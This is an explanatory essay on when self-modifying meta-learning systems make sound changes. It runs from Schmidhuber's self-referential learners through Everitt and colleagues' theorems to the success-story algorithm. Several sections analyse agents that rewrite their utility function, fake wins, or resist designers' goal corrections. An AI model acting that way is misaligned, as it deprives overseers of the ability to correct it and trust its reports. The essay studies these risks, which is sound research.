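# Soundness of Meta-Learning When Each Self-Modification Depends on Later Ones

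## What it means for a learner to change how it learns

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is learning that improves the learning procedure. Most machine learning leaves that procedure unchanged. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adapted its play to feedback, but the rule it used to adapt stayed as Samuel had written it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) puts the other early learning programs in the same class.

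A meta-learning system can also change its learning rule, and these changes are hard to judge. A new rule affects what the system learns next, which may include further learning rules, so the score right after a change can be a poor guide to the change's value. This raises the question of what could justify making the change. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed answers ranging from keeping a record of results to requiring a mathematical proof, and they do not all mean the same thing by "justify".

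### A program that edits its own editor

A small program that predicts which blocks will stay put on a table might have three routines. The predictor applies the current rule to a block. The learner revises the rule after each new example. The editor occasionally rewrites lines of the program's code, including its own.

The program's *policy* is everything in it that can change and that determines what it does next, so all three routines are part of the policy. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, "policy" often means only the mapping from situations to actions. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, gave the word this broader meaning. They treated running a learning algorithm as an action that the policy can select.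 It takes time like any other action and differs only in that it may modify the policy. The *learning procedure* is the part of the policy that turns experience into changed behaviour. In the example, this is the learner and, indirectly, the editor.

What a learner concludes from its data depends on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads it to prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) uses an example about blocks to show how much the choice of bias matters. A learner sees a small blue cube that stays on the table and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Small blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these examples. A learner that prefers to describe blocks by size and colour will settle on the rule about blue blocks, while one that looks only at shape will settle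 on the rule about cubes. Only the rule about cubes correctly predicts that a small blue sphere will roll off. Gordon and desJardins distinguish a representational bias, which determines the rules a learner can state at all, from a procedural bias, which sets the order in which it tries them.

Gordon and desJardins cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats another when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. A change of bias can therefore improve learning only for some range of problems. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept the same limit and restrict their method to task sequences in which experience can speed up later reward. Any claim that a change makes a system learn better depends on an assumption, stated or not, about future problems.

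A *change*, or self-modification, is an alteration that a system makes to its own program, parameters or learning procedure. The *successor* is the system after the change. If the editor rewrites the learner so that it considers shape first, that is both a change and a shift of bias. The alteration has to last. Ren and colleagues exclude the working state that a system builds during one task and then discards, because a system that adapts only this way starts the next task from the same setup as before. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which improved versions of a system produce the next improvements.

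Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering's definition of meta-learning requires a system to measure how early learning affects later learning, and to use those measurements to keep some strategies and discard others. If the editor overwrites lines at random and one day produces a better learner, the system has improved "merely by luck" and has not learned to learn. The definition is stricter than it needs to be for describing what a system did, but it suits questions of soundness because it requires a reason for keeping a change.

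### Two ways to build it

One design keeps the improving part out of the program's reach. Write θ for the rule that the predictor applies, φ for the settings of the learner L, and M for an outer procedure that adjusts those settings in the light of results:

θ ← L(θ, φ, new example)

φ ← M(φ, results so far)

M never changes. A genetic algorithm that evolves good learning rates for a neural network has this form. So does a learner that Gordon and desJardins sketch, which searches for logical rules whose clauses contain at most *k* conditions while an outer search picks *k*. They like this layout because engineers can tell a fault in the rules from a fault in the bias and can replace one part without rewriting the other.

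The alternative is a *self-referential* system, in which the improving part sits inside the text that it improves. If *p* is the whole program and *h* its history so far, then

p ← run(p, h)

and M has disappeared as a separate object. The program computes its own replacement, editor included.

Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, built a program that can change how it learns. The program consists of numbered cells, each holding a table of probabilities over a small set of instructions such as add, move and jump. It goes from cell to cell, draws an instruction according to the cell's table, and executes it. Two of the instructions raise or lower entries in the tables. They can act on any table, including the ones that govern how often these two instructions come up, so a run of edits can make later edits rarer, more frequent or different in kind. At one point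 in an experiment, the system had 167 of its own edits in force, and 5 of them had changed how likely one particular cell was to issue the instruction that raises probabilities.

A system with this freedom searches for solutions and for ways of searching at the same time, which enlarges the search space. Schmidhuber conceded that on many toy tasks a conventional learner will be quicker if its user supplies a suitable bias. As the block program shows, a bad edit to the predictor loses some accuracy until the learner repairs it, but a bad edit to the editor is riskier because it can spoil the repairs.

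### Why another level does not settle the question

The fixed procedure M in the layered design has a bias, because somebody chose which settings it may adjust, in what order it tries them and how long it waits before judging the results. Adding another layer, a procedure N that tunes those choices, would not fix this, because somebody would still have to choose how N works.

Gordon and desJardins describe this stack in general form as a space of hypotheses, a space of biases above it, and a space of meta-biases on top. In 1995 they knew of no system that searched more than three tiers. They also admit that a single flat system could in principle produce the same behaviour, and that "a bias shifting system is itself just another bias". The tiers help by reducing the engineering work needed to get that behaviour.

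In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Schmidhuber argued that a learner should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and that one should not stop at the first meta-level. One scheme from that period was a potentially infinite hierarchy of genetic algorithms. Each level held programs that modified the programs on the level below, and it was rewarded according to how well the lower level performed. By 1994 Schmidhuber found explicit levels unnatural. He objected to work that tunes one fixed algorithm with another because the extra level "typically just defers the credit assignment problem".

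Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions deserve credit for a later success. For the block program's learner, this means finding which revision of the rule improved predictions. For the editor, it means finding which rewrite of the learner led to better revisions. Those improvements take longer to appear and have more possible explanations. Each added level has a harder version of the problem and less data to solve it with, and whatever is at the top still needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

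Schmidhuber's remedy was a self-referential design that collapses all the levels into one. This removes the ladder, but his own systems show that changes still have to be evaluated. He wrote that his collapsed designs of 1987 lacked a convincing way to assign credit. A few years later, *A ‘Self-Referential’ Weight Matrix* described a neural network that could run and improve its own algorithm for changing its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a network's behaviour. Its top-level method for evaluating changes was gradient descent, which adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error. In the 1994 system, the program can freely edit its own probabilities, but an "unmodifiable top-level credit assignment strategy" undoes changes that did not help. This strategy was an early form of the success-story algorithm. The Gödel machine of 2003 can modify even its proof-searching part,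 but it adopts a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite will raise expected reward.

A *gate* is a rule for accepting or rejecting a proposed change. A designer can either prevent the program from changing the gate or let the program rewrite it, in which case the rewrite must first pass the old gate. So the number of levels matters less than what the gate requires and whether meeting that requirement is a good reason to make the change.

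### From Good's machine to the agents of 2026

The ambition is older than any of these systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design an even better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good gave no algorithm, and Schmidhuber (2017), in a set of slides, calls these remarks informal and contrasts them with his own "concrete algorithms" of 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003.

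The word "concrete" needs some care for 1987. The thesis came with a small self-extending language and a few empirical results, but its abstract concedes that the results contain no concrete cases of self-reference and that the available computers were too weak to make them likely. There were rivals, too. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, generated and modified its own problem-solving heuristics, though by the account of Ren and colleagues it relied heavily on its user to weed out the unproductive ones. (Schmidhuber is a co-author of that survey, so this history is in good part his own telling.)

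Most self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 have a large language model at their core. Much of what they edit is ordinary text and code, and they rarely work on anything like tables of instruction probabilities. Ren and colleagues write such an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the *scaffold*, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. They classify systems by which of the two changes.

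An agent can improve its scaffold by rewriting its prompts, reorganizing its memory, writing a new tool or altering the code that routes its work, while its weights stay frozen. It can also improve its weights, θ, by producing attempts, critiques or graded results that a training algorithm uses to update them, while the scaffold stays fixed. Scaffold edits are typically faster and easier to reverse. Weight updates need much more computation and have stable effects across the agent's whole behaviour.

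Neither kind fits either of the two designs perfectly. An agent with access to its whole scaffold can edit the code that prompts the model for the next edit, which is much like the self-reference Schmidhuber described in 1994, but every proposal still comes from the same frozen weights. Weight training is more like the layered design. The agent influences its own future through the data it generates, but it usually can't edit the training algorithm, which corresponds to M.

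### Five meanings of "sound"

To call a change sound is to say that it meets some standard, and the literature uses at least five.

- **Higher long-run value:** the system gains more reward over the rest of its life with the change than it would have gained without it.
- **A valid proof:** somebody, possibly the system itself, has derived from stated axioms that the change is an improvement.
- **A bounded error rate:** the gate that let the change through accepts harmful changes with no more than a stated probability.
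- **Preserved learnability:** given enough data, the successor can still learn what the system could have learned before the change.
- **Convergence:** the series of changes to which this one belongs settles down instead of drifting or cycling for ever.

A change can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the block program's editor removes shape from the list of features the learner may use, then makes no more edits, so the series has converged. The learner still has a rule that fits the first two examples, and it probably runs faster with fewer features to consider. But the change has destroyed learnability, because the learner can no longer tell a small blue cube from a small blue sphere and so cannot learn which one rolls away, however many more examples it sees.

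A rise in reward after a change does not prove that the change has long-run value. Schmidhuber warned in 1994 that his system would never have proof that a particular change caused such a rise. The change might have been a fluke, or even harmful, with later and better changes making up for the damage. He also noted that two changes can be beneficial together although each is harmful alone. A gate that tests each change only on its own effect will reject both, even if its error rate is excellent.

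## Why the value of one change depends on later changes

Suppose, for simplicity, that a system may make a fixed number of changes and that only the quality of its final version matters. The long-run value of a change is then the expected utility of that final version, given the change, the number of changes that remain, and the rule for choosing them.

Write *s* for the system as it stands, including its rule for choosing changes, *b* for the number of changes it may still make, and U(*s*) for how good the system is if it stops there. A change *c* turns *s* into a successor *s′*, possibly with some randomness, since an editor such as a language model may not write the same code twice. Then

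W(s, 0) = U(s)

Q(s, c, b) = E[W(s′, b − 1)]

W(s, b) = Q(s, ĉ, b), where ĉ is the change that s itself would choose with b changes left.

Q is the value of the change, and W is what a system is worth together with its remaining budget. The third line matters most. A system with changes left is worth whatever its own choices will make of it, which may be far less than the best that anybody could make of it. (A system that earns reward all along needs an extra term for the reward at each step, but the dependence on later choices stays.)

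### Three candidates for the first change

Suppose a coding agent's benchmark score, U, is 40. Change A gives the agent a better search tool, which adds 6 points at once, and each later change will add 2. Change B reorganizes the agent's code, which breaks something and lowers U by 1 point, but makes the code so much easier to edit that each later change will add 8.

If the agent may make only one change, A is better, by 46 to 39. With two changes in all, A is still better, by 48 to 47. With three, B is better, by 55 to 50. A and B themselves are the same in the second and third cases, but in the third the agent has one more step in which to use the new layout. B is an *enabling change*, one whose benefit comes mainly from the later changes it makes possible.

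The 8 points per change were an assumption about the successor. If the successor picks its edits badly and gains only 1 point from each, three changes starting with B end at 41, and A wins again with 50. For B to win with two later changes, each must add more than 5.5 points. With *k* later changes, each must add more than 2 + 7/*k* points, so with seven, each must add more than 3. If the successor gains 2 points or fewer per change, B never wins, however many changes are allowed. If the agent does not know whether its successor will gain 8 points per change or 1, it must be about 64% sure of 8 before B has the higher expected score over three changes.

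Change C replaces the agent's editable code with a fast version that nobody can edit. This gains the agent 9 points and blocks all further changes.

| Changes in all | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 39 | 49 |
| 2 | 48 | 47 | 49 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 49 |
| 3, with a successor to B that chooses badly | 50 | 41 | 49 |

*Greedy selection* means choosing the change with the best immediate score, regardless of its effect on later changes. It picks C in every row. C is the right choice when there are one or two changes, but with three it is the worst choice if B's successor is competent, and choosing it leaves no way to correct the mistake.

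### The successor is part of what has to be predicted

The example supplied the numbers 2 and 8, but a real system would have to work them out. Those numbers depend on the successor's choices, because the successor decides on the second change once the agent has made change B.

If B altered only the tools the agent uses to solve tasks, the agent could predict its successor's choices by asking what it would choose in the same position. The prediction is much harder if B altered the part that proposes and accepts edits, because the successor will then choose by a rule that the present agent does not follow. Changes to this part are the ones that matter for meta-learning. Their value depends on the successor's choices, and they also shape how the successor makes those choices. To value its own options, the successor must in turn predict its own successor, and so on.

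A finite budget stops this regress, because a system with no changes left has nothing to predict. *Backward induction* first computes U for every system that could exist when the budget runs out. It then finds which change each system with one change left would choose, and gives that system the value of the result. It repeats this for two changes left, then three. In the example, an agent that started with B and has one change left currently scores 47 and is worth 55. One that started with A scores 48 and is worth 50. With two changes left, B's successor is worth 55, A's 50 and C's 49, so the original agent should pick B.

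If every system chooses as well as possible, the third line of the definition becomes W(s, b) = max Q(s, c, b), where the maximum is over all possible changes *c*. This is the standard equation for an optimal plan. The more general version, in which each system follows its own rule, requires the same table of possible futures and a correct model of how every system in it chooses.

No real system can fill in that table. With 100 candidate changes at each step, a budget of three changes gives a million final systems, and a budget of ten gives 10²⁰. A coding agent can write far more than 100 different edits to its own code. Scoring even one result is slow and noisy because it requires running the new agent on a set of tasks, and the system makes no changes during the time spent valuing them.

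The same problem arises in the simpler setting of *metareasoning*, which is reasoning about which computations to run before acting, such as which lines of play a chess program should examine. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains why finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. The search is itself a planning problem, which brings back the regress of levels, and the number of states and actions to consider grows at each level. Designers of such programs mostly use a greedy rule instead, and there is good theory on how much performance this loses.

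### What greedy selection gets wrong

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats the choice of computations as a decision process. A reasoner must pick one of several options whose utilities it does not know. At each step it can run a computation that gives it information about one option but subtracts *c* from its utility, or it can stop and take the option that looks best. An optimal reasoner maximizes the expected utility of the option it takes, minus *c* for each computation it runs. A greedy, or *myopic*, reasoner values each computation as if at most one more were possible.

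A small case of their model shows the effect. One option succeeds with a known probability of 0.7. The other has an unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so its estimated rate is 0.5. The reasoner can run simulated trials of the unknown option. One success would raise the estimate to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so a single trial cannot change the decision and the myopic reasoner stops at once. Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4, which is 0.05 better than the known option. This happens with probability 1/3, so the expected gain is about 0.017. If each trial reduces the payoff by 0.001, stopping before the first trial is a mistake.

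Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic reasoner can stop too early but not too late. Whenever it runs a computation, the optimal reasoner also continues, though it may run a different computation. They also prove that if the myopic reasoner would stop in every situation that could still arise, so would the optimal one. From this they derive a limit on how long an optimal reasoner can continue in cases like the one above, which is 207 trials with these numbers. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a different condition. The greedy rule is optimal if returns diminish, so that each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, and otherwise it deliberates too little. The path that starts with B has rising returns (−1, then 8, then 8), so greedy selection misses it.

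These results apply only partly to self-modification, because a computation changes what the reasoner knows but not how it chooses, while a self-modification can change how it chooses too. The proof that greedy rules err by doing too little assumes that the reasoner can stop after the next step. A system that changes itself may lose that ability, so greedy selection can also do too much. Suppose an agent has 40 points, and a change would add 1 point but make its successor a reckless editor that loses 3 points on each of the two remaining changes. A greedy rule accepts the change, and the agent ends with 35 points instead of 40.

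The evidence on how often this happens in practice is mixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and it chooses which agent to modify next largely by benchmark score. Among agents with equally many offspring, one that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses the system's public logs to examine, among other things, whether better agents make better edits.

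Out of 58 tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6. The gain from an edit does not seem to grow with the parent's score. The estimated slope of gain against parent score was −0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to +0.02, so if anything the better parents gained less, perhaps because they had less left to gain. The average gain also fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations.

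The best score in the archive nevertheless rose from 20% to 50%. He's simulation used the spread of effects in the logs and the system's selection rules, but set the true effect of edits to zero on average. It still reached a median best score of 51%. Without selection, the simulated median was 24%, compared with 23% in the real run. Because the simulation takes its settings from the same logs, it shows only that selection among edits of no average benefit would be enough to explain the rise, and other explanations remain open. A high-scoring parent passes most of its lead on to its offspring, but there is no evidence in these logs that it makes the next change worth more.

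The successor's skill as an editor did affect how often edits produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts succeeded in this sense when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. The latter share fell as the agents became less like those the original editor was built for. A rule that chooses parents by score does not measure this kind of advantage directly. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement, and estimates that potential from the agent's descendants.

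*An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* found that short-term fitness predicted most, but not all, of the long-term outcome. It lists *evolvability*, the ability to adapt later, among the other influences. A long-running experiment with *E. coli* produced variants that alter the rate of beneficial mutations, which is about as close as evolution comes to an enabling change. The parallel with self-modification is loose, because yeast strains do not deliberately redesign how they mutate. Still, the yeast result is a reason not to assume that a good immediate score is worthless as a guide.

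Change C is an extreme case, since few real edits forbid all later ones, but milder edits can also do harm. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that an agent which can edit what it represents, how it updates or which edits it accepts can maintain its short-term performance while later corrections become less effective. Edits that make the learner more flexible can do similar damage. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), a change may move the learner into a family of predictors too large for its data, so that it can fit whatever it has seen but learn little about new cases. Both kinds of change fail the standard of preserved learnability, and the agent's immediate score may not reveal either failure.

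### When a change can alter the judge

Everything so far has assumed one fixed measure of success, U, but a system that can edit anything might edit U too. Suppose the coding agent has a fourth option, D, which rewrites its scoring function to always return 100. Whether D is the best change available or useless depends on which scoring function the agent uses to judge it.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this dependence for an idealized agent. At each time step, the agent takes an action with two parts, then receives an observation. One part of the action affects the world. The other chooses the policy the agent will follow at the next step, or the *utility function* it will have then. A utility function scores each history of events between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies utility *n* steps ahead by γⁿ, where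 γ is between 0 and 1.

A policy here maps the whole history so far to the next action. Only replacing the whole mapping counts as a change. An ordinary learning program that adjusts its behaviour as data comes in follows one policy throughout, so it makes no change. This definition of a change is narrower than Schmidhuber's.

The agent picks actions by a *value function*, which gives the total utility it expects. Everitt and colleagues define three. Let *h* be the history after the current step, with no record of self-modifications in it, *u* the present utility function, *u′* the one that the action installs, π the present policy and π′ the policy that the action installs. The value of an action is then

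hedonistic: E[u′(h) + γ · (value of the future if π keeps choosing, judged by whatever utility function is then in force)]

ignorant: E[u(h) + γ · (value of the future if π keeps choosing, judged by u)]

realistic: E[u(h) + γ · (value of the future if π′ chooses next, judged by u)]

The realistic version has the same structure as Q at the start of this discussion, because it is based on what the successor will actually do and keeps the measure of success fixed. The ignorant version also keeps the measure fixed, but the agent plans as if its current self would keep choosing its actions, so it ignores how the change will affect its later behaviour. In the hedonistic version, the agent values each moment as much as it will value it at the time.

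| Value function | Utility function that judges the future | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Seeks it | Cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards |
| Ignorant | Current | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Current | Avoids harmful changes | Resists changes that people want to make |

The paper's example is a chess program that submits its moves as text. A bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to return 1 in all circumstances. For a hedonistic agent, this is the best possible move, because every later moment is then worth 1 and the total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest value that any history can have. The agent gets this value however badly it then plays chess. The paper's first theorem is that, from any position, always choosing such a change is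 optimal for a hedonistic agent. In the coding example, the agent would take change D.

By the second theorem, two policies have equal ignorant values if they act identically except that one installs a different successor at some point. An ignorant agent therefore has no preference between A, B, C and D, or between any of them and a change that wrecks its own hardware, and it may make any of these changes by accident. Greedy selection ignores slightly less, since it counts a change's immediate effect.

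The result is much better for realistic agents. If the initial policy is optimal under the realistic value function, then at every later time, whatever the agent has observed, its current policy picks an action that is exactly as good by the initial utility function as the one the initial policy would have picked. To prove this, suppose the policy has chosen optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. Keeping the initial policy would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, installing the worse successor has a strictly lower expected value, so an optimal policy does not choose it. The same argument then applies at the next step. The chess program with realistic values does not change its utility function, because it can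 predict that a successor that rates every move as good will win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. Stephen Omohundro had argued informally in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues' theorems give the conditions his argument needs. They also improve on Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which showed that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict gain before doing so. The theorems drop that requirement and show that even an agent that breaks ties at random will make only changes that are harmless as judged by its current utility function.

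"Harmless" has a limited meaning here. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a successor might behave badly in situations that its predecessors' choices rule out. It does not stop the chess program from hacking the game to report false wins, because that changes the agent's observations, not its utility function. And "harmless" means harmless according to the initial utility function, which may itself be a bad one.

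### Preserving the wrong goal

If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the agent is designed to learn its goals by updating its utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. Trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run, so an agent whose designers forced it to explore may remove that requirement. Everitt and colleagues list all three problems. The last two are a problem for anyone who wants a system that keeps getting better at learning, because the agent's changes are sound when judged by long-run value under its current utility function, yet they destroy its ability to learn something it needs to know.

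The follow-up paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), is more favourable to agents that ignore later changes. It divides agents that judge the future by their current reward function into two kinds. One kind considers how a changed reward function will alter its later behaviour, and corresponds to the realistic agents in the 2016 paper. The other kind plans each step as if it would control all later steps and its objective would never change, much as ignorant agents do.

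The paper compares the agents in a grid world of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. It is corrected if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also alter the reward function itself by stepping on certain tiles. A standard reinforcement learner that maximizes whatever reward it observes sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The agent that anticipates changes avoids the user and the tiles, keeps its mistaken reward function, and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores changes has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles, so its reward function is corrected and it gathers diamonds as the designers intended.

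So the 2016 conclusion holds only if the current goal is worth protecting. Everitt and colleagues think that which kind of agent is better depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Common algorithms may already differ in this way. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards, and it may naturally ignore the effect of later changes. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for that effect.

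The follow-up also splits an assumption that the 2016 theorem needed into three. The earlier paper assumed that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on its record of self-modification. This requires that the reward function not affect the world directly, that it carry no information about how the world will develop, and that the reward depend on the state of the world and not on what the reward function has become. Real systems can violate any of these. For example, if other agents can read the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The change is then worth making by the agent's current reward function, and the argument for goal preservation fails.

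### An optimal planner has nothing to learn

The realistic theorem's most troublesome assumption for meta-learning is that the agent's initial policy is already optimal. Such an agent has solved the planning problem that backward induction was too slow for, and has done so over an unlimited future. Its successors can equal it but cannot beat it, so the theorem establishes an equality, while a theory of self-improvement would need a gain. The agent in the example could improve from 40 to 55 only because its initial choices were not optimal.

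Everitt and colleagues mention one useful kind of change, which makes the agent compute faster while behaving in essentially the same way. Their model puts no penalty on computation, so this change has zero value there, though it could be very valuable in a real system. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do, and they name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. They proved that a perfect planner with the right value function loses nothing by being able to modify itself. Their proof doesn't settle whether an imperfect planner can gain from this ability, or how it could tell.

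Language-model agents are far from perfect planners, and recent experiments on whether they keep their goals have had mixed results. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) studied coding agents that were given statements of values, such as *openness* or *conservation*, and improved themselves on ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimization problems. When the agents could also rewrite their values at every iteration, the spread in performance between agents with different starting values shrank roughly threefold. Agents that started with openness did worse than when they couldn't rewrite their values, and those that started with conservation did better. Omohundro's argument predicts that agents will protect their starting values, which should have kept their performance further apart.

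*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found more stability. Across 54 experiments with six models, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of every model's runs and persisted through more than 100 modifications. But these values were already in the first prompt the models committed. The most likely explanation may be that each model keeps writing what it was always inclined to write, which requires no foresight about successors. Neither experiment tests the theorem, since a list of values in a prompt is much less precise than a utility function and nobody checked whether the agents predicted the effects of their edits.

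*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that, in the worst case, a planner only slightly short of perfect can be much less safe than a perfect one, because a small error in optimization can let later losses grow exponentially.

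## The success-story algorithm, which undoes changes that did not pay off

A system that cannot predict what its successors will do can still record its reward and undo changes after which reward came in more slowly. Schmidhuber proposed this method in 1994, and he and his colleagues developed it into the *success-story algorithm* in 1997. Here, a change is "sound" if it leads to higher long-run value, judged in hindsight. The system keeps a change as long as it has received more reward per unit of time since the change than over longer stretches of its past. The algorithm makes no forecasts and does not bound how often it keeps a bad change.

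### One life on one clock

Most reinforcement learners get many attempts at a task from the same starting position, so they can try a way of behaving repeatedly and average the results. Schmidhuber and colleagues assume a learner with a single life, from time 0 to time *T*. Nobody resets the clock or the world between attempts, and what the learner does early can affect everything later.

R(t) is the total reward the learner has received up to time *t*. The goal at time *t* is for its average reward over the rest of its life, (R(T) − R(t))/(T − t), where *T* is the time its life ends, to exceed its current average. The current average depends on where the averaging starts. Reward over the last ten steps may be mostly luck, while the learner's whole life so far may include a long period before it had learned anything. The algorithm has to choose these starting points as it runs.

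Learning takes time, and so does testing what was learned. A learner that spends half its life finding an excellent strategy gets little reward during that half, and the strategy has to make up for the loss. Schmidhuber and colleagues argue that the convergence theorems for standard methods such as Q-learning are of little use here, because they assume unlimited experience and ignore the time learning takes.

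### The stack, the tags and the test

The algorithm stores its records on a *stack*, a pile from which it always removes the newest item first. Just before the system changes part of its policy, it saves a copy of that part on the stack. The stack also holds *tags*, each of which records a time and the total reward up to that time. The system repeats the following cycle.

1. It acts until it is about to change its policy or until an evaluation is due.
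2. Before a change, it puts a copy of the part in question on the stack. Then it makes the change.
3. When an evaluation is due at time *t*, it looks up the newest tag, (t′, R(t′)), and the tag below it, (t″, R(t″)). If there is no tag below, it uses time 0 and reward 0. It then checks whether

 (R(t) − R(t′))/(t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″))/(t − t″)

4. If so, reward has come in faster since t′ than since t″. The system keeps all its changes, adds the tag (t, R(t)) and carries on.
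5. If not, it restores the saved copies above the newest tag, which returns the policy to its state at t′. It removes that tag and goes back to step 3 with the tags that remain. If none remain, it adds a tag for the present and carries on.

A tag therefore stands for the block of changes that the system made between that tag and the next one. The algorithm keeps or undoes all the changes in a block together. It credits the block with all the reward since the tag, including reward that came only after later changes, so an early change gets credit for making later ones possible.

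Schmidhuber pointed out in 1994 that the algorithm can restore only the policy, not the environment that the policy has affected. If a changed policy has led a robot to break an object, restoring the earlier policy does not repair it.

### Why two tags are enough

Let t₁, t₂, …, tₖ be the times of the tags that survive an evaluation at time *t*, from oldest to newest. The *success-story criterion* is

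R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ)

So the average reward since any surviving tag is higher than the average since every older tag and the average over the whole life. The algorithm checks only the last of these inequalities, but the others follow by a geometrical argument.

On a plot of total reward against time, with a point for the start of life and one for each tag, the average reward between two points is the slope of the line joining them. Let sᵢ be the slope from tag i − 1 to tag i, and suppose that the slopes on the stack increase: s₁ < s₂ < … < sₖ. Let *s* be the slope from the newest tag to the present. The average reward since the tag below the newest one is a weighted average of sₖ and *s*, so *s* exceeds it exactly when *s* exceeds sₖ. Passing the test therefore adds a steeper segment to the chain. If the test fails, the algorithm removes the last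 segment, and the remaining slopes still increase. Since the chain starts with no segments, its slopes increase throughout the learner's life.

The full criterion follows because the average since tag i is higher than the average since tag i − 1. Both are weighted averages of slopes, but the second also includes sᵢ, which is less steep than every slope after tag i.

Because the slopes between successive surviving tags increase, these tags are the corners of the *lower convex hull* of the cumulative-reward curve, sampled at the evaluations. A string pulled tight underneath the points, from the start of life to the present, would bend at exactly these tags. The algorithm is in effect a standard way of computing this hull, except that it also rolls back the policy whenever it drops a point.

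The argument requires each tag to record the time of its evaluation. Bossens (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with limited prior knowledge in long-term environments*, describes a flaw in a version that instead records the time of the first change after the evaluation. If reward drops between the evaluation and that change, the slopes may stop increasing. A check of the top two tags can then pass even though an older tag has a higher average, and the system keeps changes it should have undone. Bossens closes this gap by forcing the system to make a change immediately after each evaluation.

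### When a later failure brings down an earlier change

Suppose a system has tags at times 100, 200 and 300, with total rewards of 10, 30 and 60. It earned 0.1 per step before time 100, 0.2 between times 100 and 200, and 0.3 between times 200 and 300. When it runs an evaluation at time 400, its total is 66, so it has earned only 0.06 per step since time 300.

| Tag | Average since this tag | Average since the tag below | Outcome |
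|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6/100 = 0.060 | 36/200 = 0.180 | Undo the changes made after 300 |
| 200 | 36/200 = 0.180 | 56/300 = 0.187 | Undo the changes made after 200 |
| 100 | 56/300 = 0.187 | 66/400 = 0.165 | Keep the changes made after 100 |

The system returns to its policy from time 200 and loses the changes it made between times 200 and 300, even though those hundred steps were its best.

The test can also be seen as comparing what the system has earned with what it would have earned at its old rate. Between times 100 and 200 it earned 0.2 per step. At that rate it would have had 70 by time 400, but it has only 66. By this measure, changing the policy after time 200 lost it 4 points. The changes made after time 300 would have survived only if the total had exceeded 90, while those made after time 100 needed only a total above 40.

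The reward record does not show whether the changes made after time 200 are to blame. They may have included a rewrite of the system's editor that raised reward for a while but made bad edits more likely. In that case, the bad edits after time 300 were a consequence of the rewrite, and its long-run value includes their effects. Going back only to time 300 would leave the faulty editor in place, where it could make similar mistakes. But the edits after time 300 may equally have been bad luck, which could have happened with any editor. Then the best response would be to undo only those edits and go back to earning 0.3 per step. Both cases produce the same rewards at the same times, so the algorithm treats them alike.

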